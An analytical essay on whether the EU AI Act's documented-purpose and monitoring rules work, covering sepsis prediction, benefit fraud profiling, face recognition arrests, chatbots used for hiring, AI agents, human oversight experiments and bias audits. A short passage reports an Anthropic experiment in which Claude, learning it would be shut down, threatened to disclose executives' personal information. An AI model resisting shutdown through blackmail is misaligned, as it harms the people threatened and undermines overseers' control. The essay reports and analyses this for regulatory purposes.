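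The study covered hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). One customer's records therefore contained the evidence about 20 months before other hospitals could read about it.

Epic disputed the findings, partly over what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but defined sepsis by billing codes, which the team considered imprecise. So Epic could report its figure honestly and still mislead a doctor who relied on it. Performance monitoring would reveal the gap only if the hospital defined sepsis in a way that mattered for treating patients.

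Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83 in outside tests of the original model.

Epic released a new version in 2022. It trains on each hospital's own data and uses a clinical definition of sepsis, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. They set the alert threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis:

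| Range across the four health systems | Original version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

Epic's own tests of the new version at three sites found AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86. This time the outside results were about as good as Epic's or better, so the 2021 finding should not be used to judge the current model. But by Epic's count, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

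A hospital would still need its own checks. At least 74% of the patients flagged by the new version did not develop sepsis, and the cutoff score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across sites. The 60% excludes patients who already had sepsis within the first hour, before a blood count was available. Epic recommends ignoring early scores for such patients. At Michigan they made up 30% of sepsis cases, so the model caught at most about 42% of all cases there.

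### When the documented purpose is the problem

Comparing use with the documents assumes that the documented purpose is acceptable, which it wasn't in the Dutch childcare benefits affair. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the tax authorities adopted a model in 2013 that profiled benefit applicants by their supposed risk of submitting inaccurate applications. The public learned about it in 2019. Over six years, the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Families fell into debt, and the government resigned in 2021.

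The model did not cause all this alone, because the authorities also applied very harsh rules on enforcement and penalties. Officials had adopted the model to profile applicants and used it for that, so an inspector who compared its use with its purpose would have found that they matched. The warning signs were in its effects, such as who was accused and how many accusations were false.

Smart Check faced a similar objection before its pilot. In March 2022, Amsterdam's Participation Council, which represents people on benefits, wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. The council considered it disproportionate to screen everyone with an algorithm when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Even a perfectly fair pilot would not have resolved that objection. The city had carried out a human rights impact assessment and still went ahead.

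### How common are such departures?

These cases show that real use and real results can depart from what the documents describe, even after careful preparation. They are not a random sample, so we can't use them to estimate how often this happens. Wrongful arrests attract reporters because someone went to jail, and Amsterdam interested Lighthouse Reports partly because the city had tried so hard to be fair.

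The Washington Post came closer to measuring how often police depart from documented use, because it looked at many departments. It identified 75 that used face recognition, and 40 of them shared records about cases that led to arrests. Records from 17 of the 40 were too vague to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Of the remaining 23 departments, 15 (65%) had arrested people matched by face recognition without other evidence linking them to the crime.

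The true share among the 40 departments could be anywhere from 38%, if none of the 17 with vague records had made an uncorroborated arrest, to 80%, if all of them had. For all 75 departments, the same reasoning gives a range from 20% to 89%, which is too wide to be much use. The 75 are also not a random sample of US police departments. Clearview AI, just one face recognition company, has told potential investors that 3,100 departments use its tools.

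A department also counts among the 15 whether it made one such arrest or fifty. The figure therefore shows that the practice was not confined to a few rogue departments, but not what share of searches or arrests broke the rule. Similarly, if each of 100 employers wrongly used hiring software meant for junior jobs for one vacancy in every hundred, all the employers would have departed from the documented purpose, but 99% of the rankings would have complied.

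Yu and Wessler list 14 people whom police wrongly arrested after false matches. Vernau and Osorio are not on the list, so the public record includes at least 16. Nobody can calculate a rate of wrongful arrest from this count without knowing how many arrests followed a match in total. Many cases probably remain hidden, since when the Post published its investigation, only seven states had laws explicitly requiring police or prosecutors to disclose such searches.

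To settle the question, a researcher would need a random sample of deployers, including ones with no known problem. In the EU, the researcher could find public authorities in the database of high-risk systems, but private employers do not have to register their use, so finding them would require customer lists from providers. If every deployer answered, a sample of about 385 would be enough to estimate the share that depart from the instructions to within five percentage points. If 40% refused, as nearly half the departments effectively did with the Post, the possible range for that share would again be tens of points wide. A market surveillance authority is therefore better placed to do this study than a newspaper or a university.

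For each deployer, the researcher would need the instructions that applied at the time and a random sample of decisions, with the purpose, human checks and final outcome of each. Automatic logs don't include some of this, such as what other evidence a detective had, so someone has to write it down when the decision is made. The researcher should also define what counts as a departure before looking at the data, and record harm separately so that a harmless shortcut does not count the same as a wrongful arrest.

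The researcher would also have to collect the logs within six months of the decisions, because deployers may delete them after that.

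## Can a documented purpose bind general-purpose systems and agents?

Smart Check scored benefit applications and the Epic model predicts sepsis, so investigators knew which task to compare with the documents. A general-purpose chatbot has no single task. An office worker can use it to draft a speech and then to rank job applicants, and the company that provides it may never find out about the ranking. AI agents make the comparison even harder because they plan a task and carry it out using other software, such as email and databases, so nobody writes down each step in advance.

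The AI Act has no separate category for agents. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) sort common agents into nine groups by what they do, and note that the vast majority share the same basic design. An agent that screens CVs falls under all the high-risk rules, while the provider of one that summarises meeting notes may have only transparency duties. Both agents can use identical technology, so their purpose has to determine which rules apply, and who decides that purpose matters a great deal.

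### Broad marketing brings high-risk uses with it

Under the European Commission's draft classification guidelines of May 2026, the provider sets a system's intended purpose through everything it publishes about the product, not through a single clause. If a company presents a system as suitable for all kinds of tasks and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, especially if they are feasible and foreseeable given what the system can do.

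Suppose a chatbot company advertises "one assistant for every task at work", and its website shows a recruiter comparing candidates. Under the draft, the chatbot is a high-risk system from the day it goes on sale, even if no customer has used it to rank candidates. The company would need risk management, technical documentation and post-market monitoring that cover hiring. Since the slogan excludes no use, these measures might have to cover credit scoring and exam grading too.

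Nannini and colleagues describe two options for a company that cannot predict what customers will do with its product. It can restrict the product's purpose through both contracts and technical controls, or it can design for the strictest rules that a foreseeable use would trigger. The Commission's draft is less demanding about restrictions, since it calls for consistent limits in all documents and marketing but does not expressly require the product to refuse excluded tasks. A chatbot could therefore stay outside the high-risk category even if it would rank 100 CVs on request.

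A usage policy that allows hiring decisions as long as a person reviews them would not be enough, because it does not exclude hiring.

The Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for the guidelines, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026). It took comments until 23 July and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a blog post by the software vendor Secure Privacy. No final version appears to have come out by early December.

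### Who should answer for the user's choice?

Chatbot companies can object that they do not choose the task. DLA Piper similarly argues that the user of a multi-purpose system defines its intended purpose and may therefore take on the provider's duties. It warns that the draft in effect creates a presumption against broadly marketed systems, which "may set a high bar" for companies that want to avoid the high-risk category. Many of these companies advertise uses in recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions.

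Testing is the practical side of this objection. The software company in the CV example can test its ranking system on applicants for junior office jobs, but a chatbot company cannot test its product for every vacancy, loan and exam in 27 countries. An accuracy figure averaged over all those uses would be almost useless to an employer.

The Act defines the intended purpose as the use the provider specifies in its own materials, which conflicts with the argument that the user defines it. The testing problem is real, but the chatbot company's marketing partly created it. If the company wants to sell to recruiters, it can test and document hiring as a separate use, as its specialised competitor has to. Otherwise, it can take the recruiter off its website and exclude hiring in all its materials.

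The weakness of the Commission's approach, however, is how easily a company can take its chatbot out of the high-risk category. Once it has done so, Article 72 does not require it to check whether customers respect the limits, and recruiters may carry on as before. *Regulating AI Agents* says it is unsettled whether authorities may look past a provider's stated purpose to actual use, and welcomes the draft as "much-needed clarity". The draft lets authorities consider a product's whole presentation, but it equates intended use with the purpose the provider defines, so what customers actually do counts only indirectly.

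### Several tools, one system

An employer could also divide the ranking among several tools. One might extract qualifications from CVs, another summarise each applicant's experience, and a third sort the summaries. The European Commission would assess them as a single system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. The exemption for narrow procedural tasks would then not apply to the individual tools. The same reasoning applies to agents whose linked actions serve an intended high-risk purpose. A tool that only books interviews could stay outside the high-risk category, as long as it is separate and does not influence the choice of candidates.

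*Boiling the Frog* (2026), which presents a safety benchmark for agents, suggests that the Commission's reading could bring all general-purpose AI models into the high-risk category. It also argues that if an employee uses a general-purpose agent to filter job applications, the company that supplies the agent has the provider's duties, because human involvement cannot change a system's purpose.

Both conclusions go too far. The Commission's rule applies to systems that someone has configured for a listed use, and it does not classify the models inside them. Its remark on human involvement is aimed at companies that hope to escape the rules by adding a human reviewer. Article 25 of the Act separately covers customers who give a system a new purpose.

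### When an employer becomes the provider

Under Article 25, a deployer, importer, distributor or other third party takes on the provider's duties if it does one of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards
- changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk

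A chatbot is most likely to become high-risk through a change of purpose, but the Act sets no threshold for such a change. A recruiter who once asks a chatbot to compare two CVs has hardly created a new hiring system. An HR department probably has created one if it writes permanent scoring instructions, connects the chatbot to its application inbox and uses the scores for every vacancy. Many cases fall between these two, and the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on them.

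The original company then stops being the provider of that specific system but must help the new one. The Digital Omnibus made this duty more concrete. According to the Official Journal of the European Union, the help must include, where relevant:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess whether the system meets the provider's obligations
- information about known limitations and failure modes
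- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

The original company owes none of this if it has "clearly specified" that customers must not change its system into a high-risk one. This is fair, because the company should not have to open its files to a customer that ignored its terms. But the result is awkward for job applicants, because an employer that ignores a clear ban takes on all the duties of a provider with the least information for meeting them.

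Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its AI components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs, which may help the employer a little. The rule exempts some open-source suppliers but not suppliers that have ruled out high-risk use. Still, an employer with a standard subscription for 20 recruiters is poorly placed to negotiate a special agreement.

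### An employer ranks applicants with a chatbot

Suppose that in 2028 the employer in the CV example cancels its specialised software and sets up a general chatbot instead. The HR department writes instructions for scoring each CV from 1 to 100, and recruiters invite the 20 highest-scoring applicants. Ranking applicants is a high-risk use whichever product the employer chooses, but the chatbot company's materials affect who has the provider's duties:

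| What the chatbot company publishes | Provider of the ranking system | What the company owes the employer |
|---|---|---|
| "For every task at work", with a recruiting example | Chatbot company | Instructions for use that cover hiring, along with the provider's other duties |
| "For drafting and summarising text", with nothing about high-risk uses | Employer | Documentation, known limitations and technical access |
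| The same limits, plus a clear ban on changing the chatbot into a high-risk system | Employer | Nothing under the duty to help a new provider |

With the broad slogan, the employer is still a deployer, as it was with the specialised software. But the chatbot company may believe its product is not high-risk and have no instructions on hiring for the employer to follow. The employer should ask for them before it ranks anyone.

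The duty to help a new provider seems to apply to few general-purpose chatbots. Under the draft guidelines, a company that markets its chatbot broadly already has the duties of a high-risk provider. A company that clearly rules out changing its chatbot into a high-risk system is exempt from helping. The duty therefore matters mainly for companies that describe a limited purpose without mentioning such changes.

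If the employer becomes the provider, it takes on all of a provider's duties, from risk analysis to post-market monitoring. It can do some of the testing itself, for instance by having recruiters judge a sample of CVs without seeing the scores.

Updates are harder to deal with. If the chatbot company replaces the underlying model, an applicant who scored 81 on Monday might score 64 on Tuesday, and the employer may not know why. Unless the employer can stay on one version or get notice of changes, its test results may no longer apply to the rankings it is using. If it can do neither, the sensible choice is not to rank applicants with the chatbot.

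The employer may not know that it has a ranking system. A recruiter who pastes 30 CVs into a personal chatbot account to rank them leaves no record in the employer's logs. A ban will deter some people, but a manager will probably learn more by asking recruiters how they draw up their shortlists, without threatening to punish them.

### What chatbot companies can learn about use

A usage policy sets out permitted uses, but a company needs other methods to find out how customers actually use its system. One is abuse detection, in which software scans conversations for signs of banned activity and refers suspicious accounts to staff. This works best for requests that look harmful, whereas a request to rank CVs looks like ordinary office work and could come from an employer, a careers adviser or a student doing an exercise.

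Rare uses are also hard to detect reliably. Suppose users rank real applicants in one conversation out of 10,000, and a detector catches 90% of these conversations but wrongly flags 0.5% of all others. In a million conversations, it would flag 90 correctly and about 5,000 wrongly, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be right. The company could check a sample of the flags to estimate how common the practice is, but it should not suspend accounts based on the flags alone.

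Analysts can use privacy-preserving methods to find patterns across many conversations. Typically, an AI model summarises each conversation without names or other personal details, software groups similar summaries, and analysts see only descriptions of groups above a minimum size. They might discover a use that nobody had thought to look for, such as comparing job candidates, but if few people use the chatbot this way, the group may be too small to appear.

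Published usage studies do not yet fill the gap. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used automated classifiers to sort about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, without anyone reading the users' messages. Practical guidance, information seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of the conversations. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to more than 70%.

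The sample covers only consumer accounts, leaving out business subscriptions and the API that other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their own software, which is where an employer would be most likely to set up a regular ranking process. The categories also describe the kind of help people wanted, not whether it affected someone else. An applicant polishing a cover letter and a recruiter drafting a rejection could both count as writing. The data are also too old to be much use for understanding today's agents.

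A more useful study would sort conversations by the areas in Annex III and record whether the output contributed to a decision about another person. It would include business accounts whose owners agree to take part. It would still miss some use, because some contracts prevent the chatbot company from storing conversations and some customers run downloadable models on their own computers. Only the employer can monitor use in those cases.

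A company that has excluded hiring from its chatbot's documented purpose may also prefer not to count how many customers use it for hiring. Evidence that thousands of customers rank applicants with the chatbot would not change the documented purpose, but the exclusion would look less sincere if the company kept promoting the chatbot to those customers.

### Agents that choose their own steps

An agent's documented purpose may state only its task, but a lot can go wrong in how it carries that task out. *Regulating AI Agents* opens with an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic asked its model Claude to run an office vending machine at a profit. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave employees steep discounts when they asked. A later version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation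 5.

The agent had the same purpose in both offices, but it dealt with different people, and the good results did not carry over. The losses were trivial, but a provider that tests a hiring agent with one cooperative employer could make the same mistake by assuming the agent will work as well with the next.

An agent can also pursue its task by harmful means. *Regulating AI Agents* describes another Anthropic experiment, in which Claude had a broad goal, such as promoting US industrial competitiveness, and access to a simulated company's emails. It learned from the emails that the company's leaders planned to shut it down and threatened to disclose personal information unless they cancelled the plan.

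An agent's own choice of a harmful step, such as blackmail, is better treated as a risk of its intended use, even though no provider would document blackmail as part of the agent's purpose. The EU's concept of foreseeable misuse fits poorly if nobody told the agent to threaten anyone, because it covers misuse resulting from human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Under this reading, the provider of a high-risk agent would have to analyse and reduce the risk, and could not blame the customer.

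If an agent caused serious harm in this way outside an experiment, its provider might not have to report it under Article 73, which covers only high-risk systems. An agent for general office work could cause the same harm as a hiring agent but fall outside the rule because of its documented purpose. However, providers of the most powerful models have separate reporting duties.

A provider can write a purpose that limits an agent's steps as well as its task, since the legal definition includes the conditions of use. Nannini and colleagues recommend starting with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. For a hiring agent, the resulting conditions might be:

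- It reads applications for one vacancy, from one folder.
- It can propose a ranking but cannot send email.
- It cannot search the web for information about applicants.
- It stops and asks a recruiter if an application is incomplete.

The provider should use the software around the model to enforce limits on what an agent may do, for instance by giving the agent read-only access to a folder. Instructing the model not to send email is weaker, because the model may not follow the instruction. A list of permitted actions makes monitoring fairly simple, because the provider can compare each logged action with the list. Even a single attempt to send an email then counts as a departure, whatever the reason.

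Checking an agent's actions against the list does not reveal harm caused by permitted steps. An agent with read-only access to one folder can still put everyone with a career break at the bottom of its ranking, so the employer must also compare outcomes between groups. Tight limits also make the agent less useful, and customers will ask the provider to loosen them.

Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. This is a legal argument, not a finding from tests of agents, and how widely it applies depends on how much drift providers can trace. A provider that logs every external action, records model versions and repeats its tests can trace much of it, though perhaps not why an agent chose one permitted step over another.

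*Regulating AI Agents* criticizes the Act more broadly for assuming that a system has clear boundaries and fairly stable risks, and that people can divide responsibility for it into separate roles. The Act's accuracy requirement also assumes there is a standard for judging whether an output is correct. An employer can compare an agent's shortlist with one drawn up by recruiters, but has no comparable standard for an agent told to "improve our recruitment". The criticism is convincing for such open-ended tasks, but the Act's approach still works reasonably well for a hiring agent with a fixed task and a short list of permitted actions.

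### What would settle the dispute

The Commission could resolve much of the legal uncertainty. Besides the final classification guidelines, it plans guidance on responsibilities along the AI value chain and on substantial modification, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. The Commission should explain how much a customer has to do before it becomes the provider, whether a company that excludes a use must also try to block it, and what a company must do once it knows that many customers ignore the exclusion. Only the Court of Justice can give binding answers, and the rules for hiring tools do not start until December 2027, so a judgment is probably years away.

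A chatbot company could test whether documents influence what customers do. It could take 6,000 business accounts whose owners have agreed to the analysis and divide them at random into three equal groups. One group would have only a clause in the terms excluding hiring. Another would also see a warning whenever a request looked like ranking applicants. In the third, the chatbot would refuse such requests. If 10% of accounts with only the clause ranked applicants, groups of 2,000 would be large enough to detect a drop to 7% in either of the other groups.

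An independent researcher should also ask the recruiters what they did next, because some of those who met a refusal would have opened another chatbot. If warnings or refusals led recruiters to use chatbots much less for ranking applicants, authorities would have good reason to expect companies that exclude hiring to do more than write a clause. If recruiters mostly switched products, monitoring would work better at the employer.

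## Do the people told to watch notice harm and report it?

Monitoring at the employer depends on a recruiter noticing that the rankings look wrong, the employer telling the provider, and an authority acting on the report. Nobody can observe whether this happens under the AI Act, because its high-risk rules do not apply yet. But researchers have tested human reviewers in an experiment, and New York City and the US medical device regulator have several years of experience with comparable duties.

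### Recruiters and lenders with a biased adviser

The most relevant experiment comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) tested whether professionals correct an AI system that discriminates. The researchers first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes, then used the results to train two systems to predict who would do well. One took gender and nationality into account, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The other ignored both characteristics, so the researchers called it fair. They built a similar pair of systems for lending, based on how much people repaid in a game.

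In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. About a third of them decided alone, a third had advice from a fair system, and a third had advice from a discriminatory one. All participants earned more if the applicant they chose did well. The researchers told the group with the discriminatory system that it used gender and nationality, and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

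Despite that warning, participants followed the discriminatory advice as readily as others followed the fair advice. Those who decided alone favoured women, those given fair advice showed no gender preference, and those given discriminatory advice favoured men and disadvantaged Italians. Fair advice did not remove bias by nationality. German and Italian participants also tended to prefer people of their own nationality.

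Participants mostly did not simply obey the AI. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, reports that they chose an applicant with a clearly better grade only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random.

Even weak influence can change the overall result if it consistently pushes the same way. Suppose recruiters choosing between a man and a woman would pick the woman in 52 of 100 pairs on their own, and a system recommends the man in 80 of those pairs. If the recruiters follow the system in one pair out of ten and decide for themselves in the rest, they pick the woman in about 49 pairs, so their small preference for women becomes a small preference for men.

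The percentages don't carry over directly to an HR department. The job in the study was only adding up numbers, participants in the hiring part earned about €6 on average, and nobody risked a discrimination claim. Most participants would have earned more by always following either system, so the payments rewarded accurate predictions whether or not they were fair. Participants were also asked to choose applicants, not to look for discrimination, and they had nobody to report it to. A trained reviewer with the authority that the AI Act requires might do better. Still, EU Policy Lab (2025), the part of the Joint Research Centre that ran the study, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

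The findings from follow-up interviews with 13 participants probably apply better to real workplaces. Participants put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override a system and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. Recruiters in real companies rarely get that feedback either.

Other research found people trusting AI advice too much. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, a Parliament Magazine article from the early months of ChatGPT, describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor algorithmic advice, even with several rounds to learn and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The article also mentions child welfare experts in the UK who corrected wrong advice, so reviewers can succeed in some settings.

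The two experiments are compatible if people are bad at telling good advice from bad, because they may then ignore much of the good advice and still accept some of the bad. There is still little evidence from real hiring. Kaya and Bogers (2026) compared the fairness of human, AI and AI-assisted hiring decisions and describe such comparisons as scarce.

Even an excellent reviewer may not have the information to notice discrimination. The six-point shortlisting gap in the earlier example amounted to only 12 people a quarter, or less than one a week, divided among several recruiters. Each rejection may look reasonable. The employer should therefore show recruiters regular totals by group and ask them to record why they override a ranking. Gaudeul and colleagues make similar recommendations, including showing decision-makers data on their own performance and biases.

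### New York's bias audits

A company can notice harm and still not report it. New York City tried to prevent this with Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool.

Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers for audit reports and notices about five months after the law took effect (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

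The other 373 employers may not have broken the law. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one might need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool, and outsiders cannot check the decision. Some employers may also have stopped using the tools. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some had done so even though the city was not enforcing the law.

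Employers also have a financial reason not to look for bias. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year and notes that a discrimination case can cost much more. A published audit with bad results could help someone bring such a case.

The audits that employers did publish may make their tools look fairer than they are. The law requires each audit to report, for every group, the ratio of selection rates used in the four-fifths rule, which sets a threshold of 0.8. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports that 96% of the ratios Wright and colleagues collected were above that threshold. In the 116 audits collected for the paper itself, many tools could fall below the threshold after accounting for applicants whose sex or ethnicity was missing from the data.

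Missing data can greatly change an audit's result. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.8. It also rejects 20 people who did not state their sex. If all 20 were women, the women's rate would fall to 33% and the ratio to 0.67. If all 20 were men, the ratio would rise to 0.96. An audit that leaves these people out and reports only 0.8 greatly overstates how precisely the ratio is known.

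The city could have caught such problems, but its checks were poor. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by the New York State Comptroller, the state's auditor, covering July 2023 to June 2025. The city department in charge found one problem in 32 published audits, while state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The state auditors also made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75% never reached the department.

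Under those conditions, a lack of complaints was no evidence that applicants were being treated fairly. The Comptroller called the enforcement system "ineffective". The department agreed to most of the recommendations and plans to interview employers and have them demonstrate their tools where appropriate.

City & State (2026) reported in August on a separate state audit that covered AI use by the city's own agencies, which the agencies report themselves. The city replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools. That could mean that agencies are reporting more fully, or just that they are using more AI.

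The incentives will be much the same in the EU, where the provider first decides whether its own system is high-risk. But EU authorities are better placed to question that decision, because providers that claim an exemption must register it and authorities can demand documents without waiting for a complaint. New York's law gave the department no power to investigate proactively. The EU's penalties are also larger, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for a deployer that breaches Article 26.

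Unlike New York, the EU does not require employers to commission a bias audit or publish results by group. So a researcher who wanted to repeat the New York study in Paris or Madrid would have no audit reports to look for.

### What US reports on medical AI leave out

A company's report of a problem is useful only if someone can learn from it, and experience with medical devices in the US suggests that many reports are not useful. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined 943 reports about AI devices that manufacturers and others sent to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) between 2010 and 2023.

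None of the reports gave the location of the event, 32% lacked the date, and 30% lacked the reporter's occupation. Among reports on medical devices in general, 22% lacked the date and 13% the occupation. Without the date and location, an investigator cannot tell whether a fault appeared after an update or only in one hospital.

Some of the categories were misleading too. Two reports recorded a death, but in one the family said it was unrelated to the device, and in the other nothing indicated that the device was involved. A third recorded an injury after a heart test missed a problem, and the manufacturer later traced the error to a human analyst. The injury was still worth reporting because the patient needed urgent treatment, but someone who only counted injuries would blame the software for it.

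More than 98% of the reports concerned fewer than five devices. Those devices may be the worst, or their manufacturers may be the most conscientious about reporting, and Babic and colleagues point out that nobody can tell which without knowing how often people use each device. A product with 100 reports from a million uses has a far lower reporting rate than one with five reports from a thousand.

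Reports about individual patients also miss faults that only show up across a group. Suppose a system gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, but only 30 have it. The system is badly wrong overall, but no single result proves it, because a patient with an 80% chance of having the disease may still be healthy. Similarly, no single rejection proves that a ranking system rejects slightly too many women.

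Many dangerous products may never appear in the reports. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 AI devices, 43 of which manufacturers had recalled. They found no matching entry for 22 of the 43 in the FDA's reports or in safety notices from 18 European countries. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* likewise found that, in an older group of devices, slightly more had been recalled (5.8%) than had a reported adverse event (5.2%).

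Problems with how people used a device were more strongly linked to recalls. Manufacturers had recalled 12 of the 31 devices with a reported usage problem, compared with 31 of the other 872. These numbers are small, and after Ren and colleagues adjusted for other factors, the plausible effects ranged from none to a roughly elevenfold risk. A safety notice may also announce the same fault that led to the recall, in which case it gave no early warning. Still, the result is a good reason to monitor how people use a device as well as its accuracy.

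The EU's rules will avoid some of these weaknesses. Article 72 requires providers to analyse performance data, so they don't have to rely on reports of single events. Article 73 covers breaches of fundamental rights, which the FDA's categories of death, injury and malfunction do not. But Article 73 applies only once serious harm has occurred, so EU authorities will hear about fewer near misses. In the US, manufacturers must also report malfunctions that would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone if they happened again, and malfunctions made up 91% of the US reports.

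The Commission could prevent the most obvious gaps when it finalises its reporting form. For a hiring tool, the form should ask for the software version, the type of vacancy, the dates and the number of applicants the system ranked in that period. An authority could then compare reports from different employers and calculate the rate of reported harm per applicant.

### Why bad news stays with the employer

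A provider of hiring software depends on its customers for most of the evidence, because they hold the final decisions, the complaints and often the logs, but many may be unable to provide it. In *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, Sharma describes readiness checks at about a dozen organisations. They typically had a policy on keeping records, but often could not prove that it covered their AI systems or that anyone knew how to retrieve the logs. When he asked how staff would report a dangerous output and at what point they would suspend the system, "the room often goes quiet". Sharma sells this kind of help as a consultant, and a dozen clients are not a representative sample, but any employer can easily ask itself the same questions.

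Reporting also creates immediate problems for the employer, which has to stop using the rankings, explain itself to an authority and perhaps face claims from rejected applicants. If it says nothing, it may avoid all of these problems.

The employers with the weakest oversight have the most to lose from a suspension. In the CV example, an employer whose recruiters already read all 2,200 applications a quarter would need little extra time without the rankings. An employer that rejects 1,240 of them unread would have to read about 95 more CVs a week, around eight hours' work at five minutes each. It would also have to hand over logs showing that it had rejected applicants without reading their CVs.

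The provider may hesitate to report harm because a report may alarm hundreds of customers and help its competitors. It may prefer to treat each complaint as a local problem and fix it quietly.

A sales contract can make honesty cheaper. The software company and the employer could agree that:

- the employer sends totals by vacancy and software version every quarter, including quarters in which it found no problem
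- the employer keeps the relevant logs until any investigation ends, even if that takes longer than six months
- the company tells all its customers about a confirmed fault without naming the employer that found it
- the company pays for some of the extra work if a fault in its software leads to a suspension

If only customers with problems write in, the company cannot distinguish an employer with no problems from one that never looked. Collecting quarterly totals from every customer gives the company a reason to call any that don't send them.

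However, a contract does not help if both sides would rather keep a problem quiet, and the recruiter who noticed it may then be the only person willing to report it. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act. These rules prohibit retaliation, let people report directly to an authority and require companies with at least 50 workers to have an internal reporting channel. A recruiter who reasonably suspects that her employer is ignoring the instructions would be covered. Her position is less clear if the employer follows every rule and the rankings still look unfair, because she may have found harm but no breach of the Act.

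### What a rejected applicant can do

People outside the company can also report a problem if they learn enough to suspect one. Under Article 86, a person can ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. This right covers Annex III systems other than those for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree, and the person must believe that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. A rejected job applicant could often meet these conditions.

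The employer might tell an applicant that the software ranked her 64th out of 80 because it counted only two years of relevant experience. If she has six, she can challenge the error. But the explanation covers only her case, so she will not learn whether the software also undercounted other women's experience.

Article 85 lets any person or organisation with grounds to believe that someone has breached the Act complain to the market surveillance authority. Complainants do not have to be victims, so a trade union or a researcher could collect several cases and submit them together. The authority must take complaints into account, but the Act sets no deadline for a reply. Under data protection law, by contrast, complainants can go to court if an authority does not update them within three months.

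Authorities could learn from New York by testing their own complaint lines before the rules take effect. In an afternoon, an official could pose as a rejected applicant, call the general number 20 times and count how many calls reach someone who knows what a high-risk AI system is.

A complainant can also consult the EU database set up under Article 71. Article 49 requires providers to register most Annex III systems there before launch. The public entry must state the system's intended purpose and whether it is still on the market. It must also include the instructions for use, except for systems used in law enforcement and migration. If an applicant for a senior job knows which software ranked her, she could look it up and find that its provider intended it only for junior jobs.

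An applicant who wants to look up the system in the database first has to find out the product's name, because the notice that employers must give applicants does not have to include it. The database also has no field for incident reports or results by group. Requiring employers to put the system's registration number in the notice would be a simple improvement.

### Equality bodies now ask through another authority

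Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities, can look beyond a single case. The original Article 77 let them request documents directly from providers and deployers of Annex III systems, as long as they informed the market surveillance authority. Under the Digital Omnibus, they instead send the request to that authority, which must respond without undue delay.

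The change has some advantages. A company deals with one authority instead of several, and the market surveillance authority may already have the file. The authority also learns early that an equality body is worried about a product. The recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union add that both sides must cooperate, and that rights bodies keep any power under other laws to ask companies directly.

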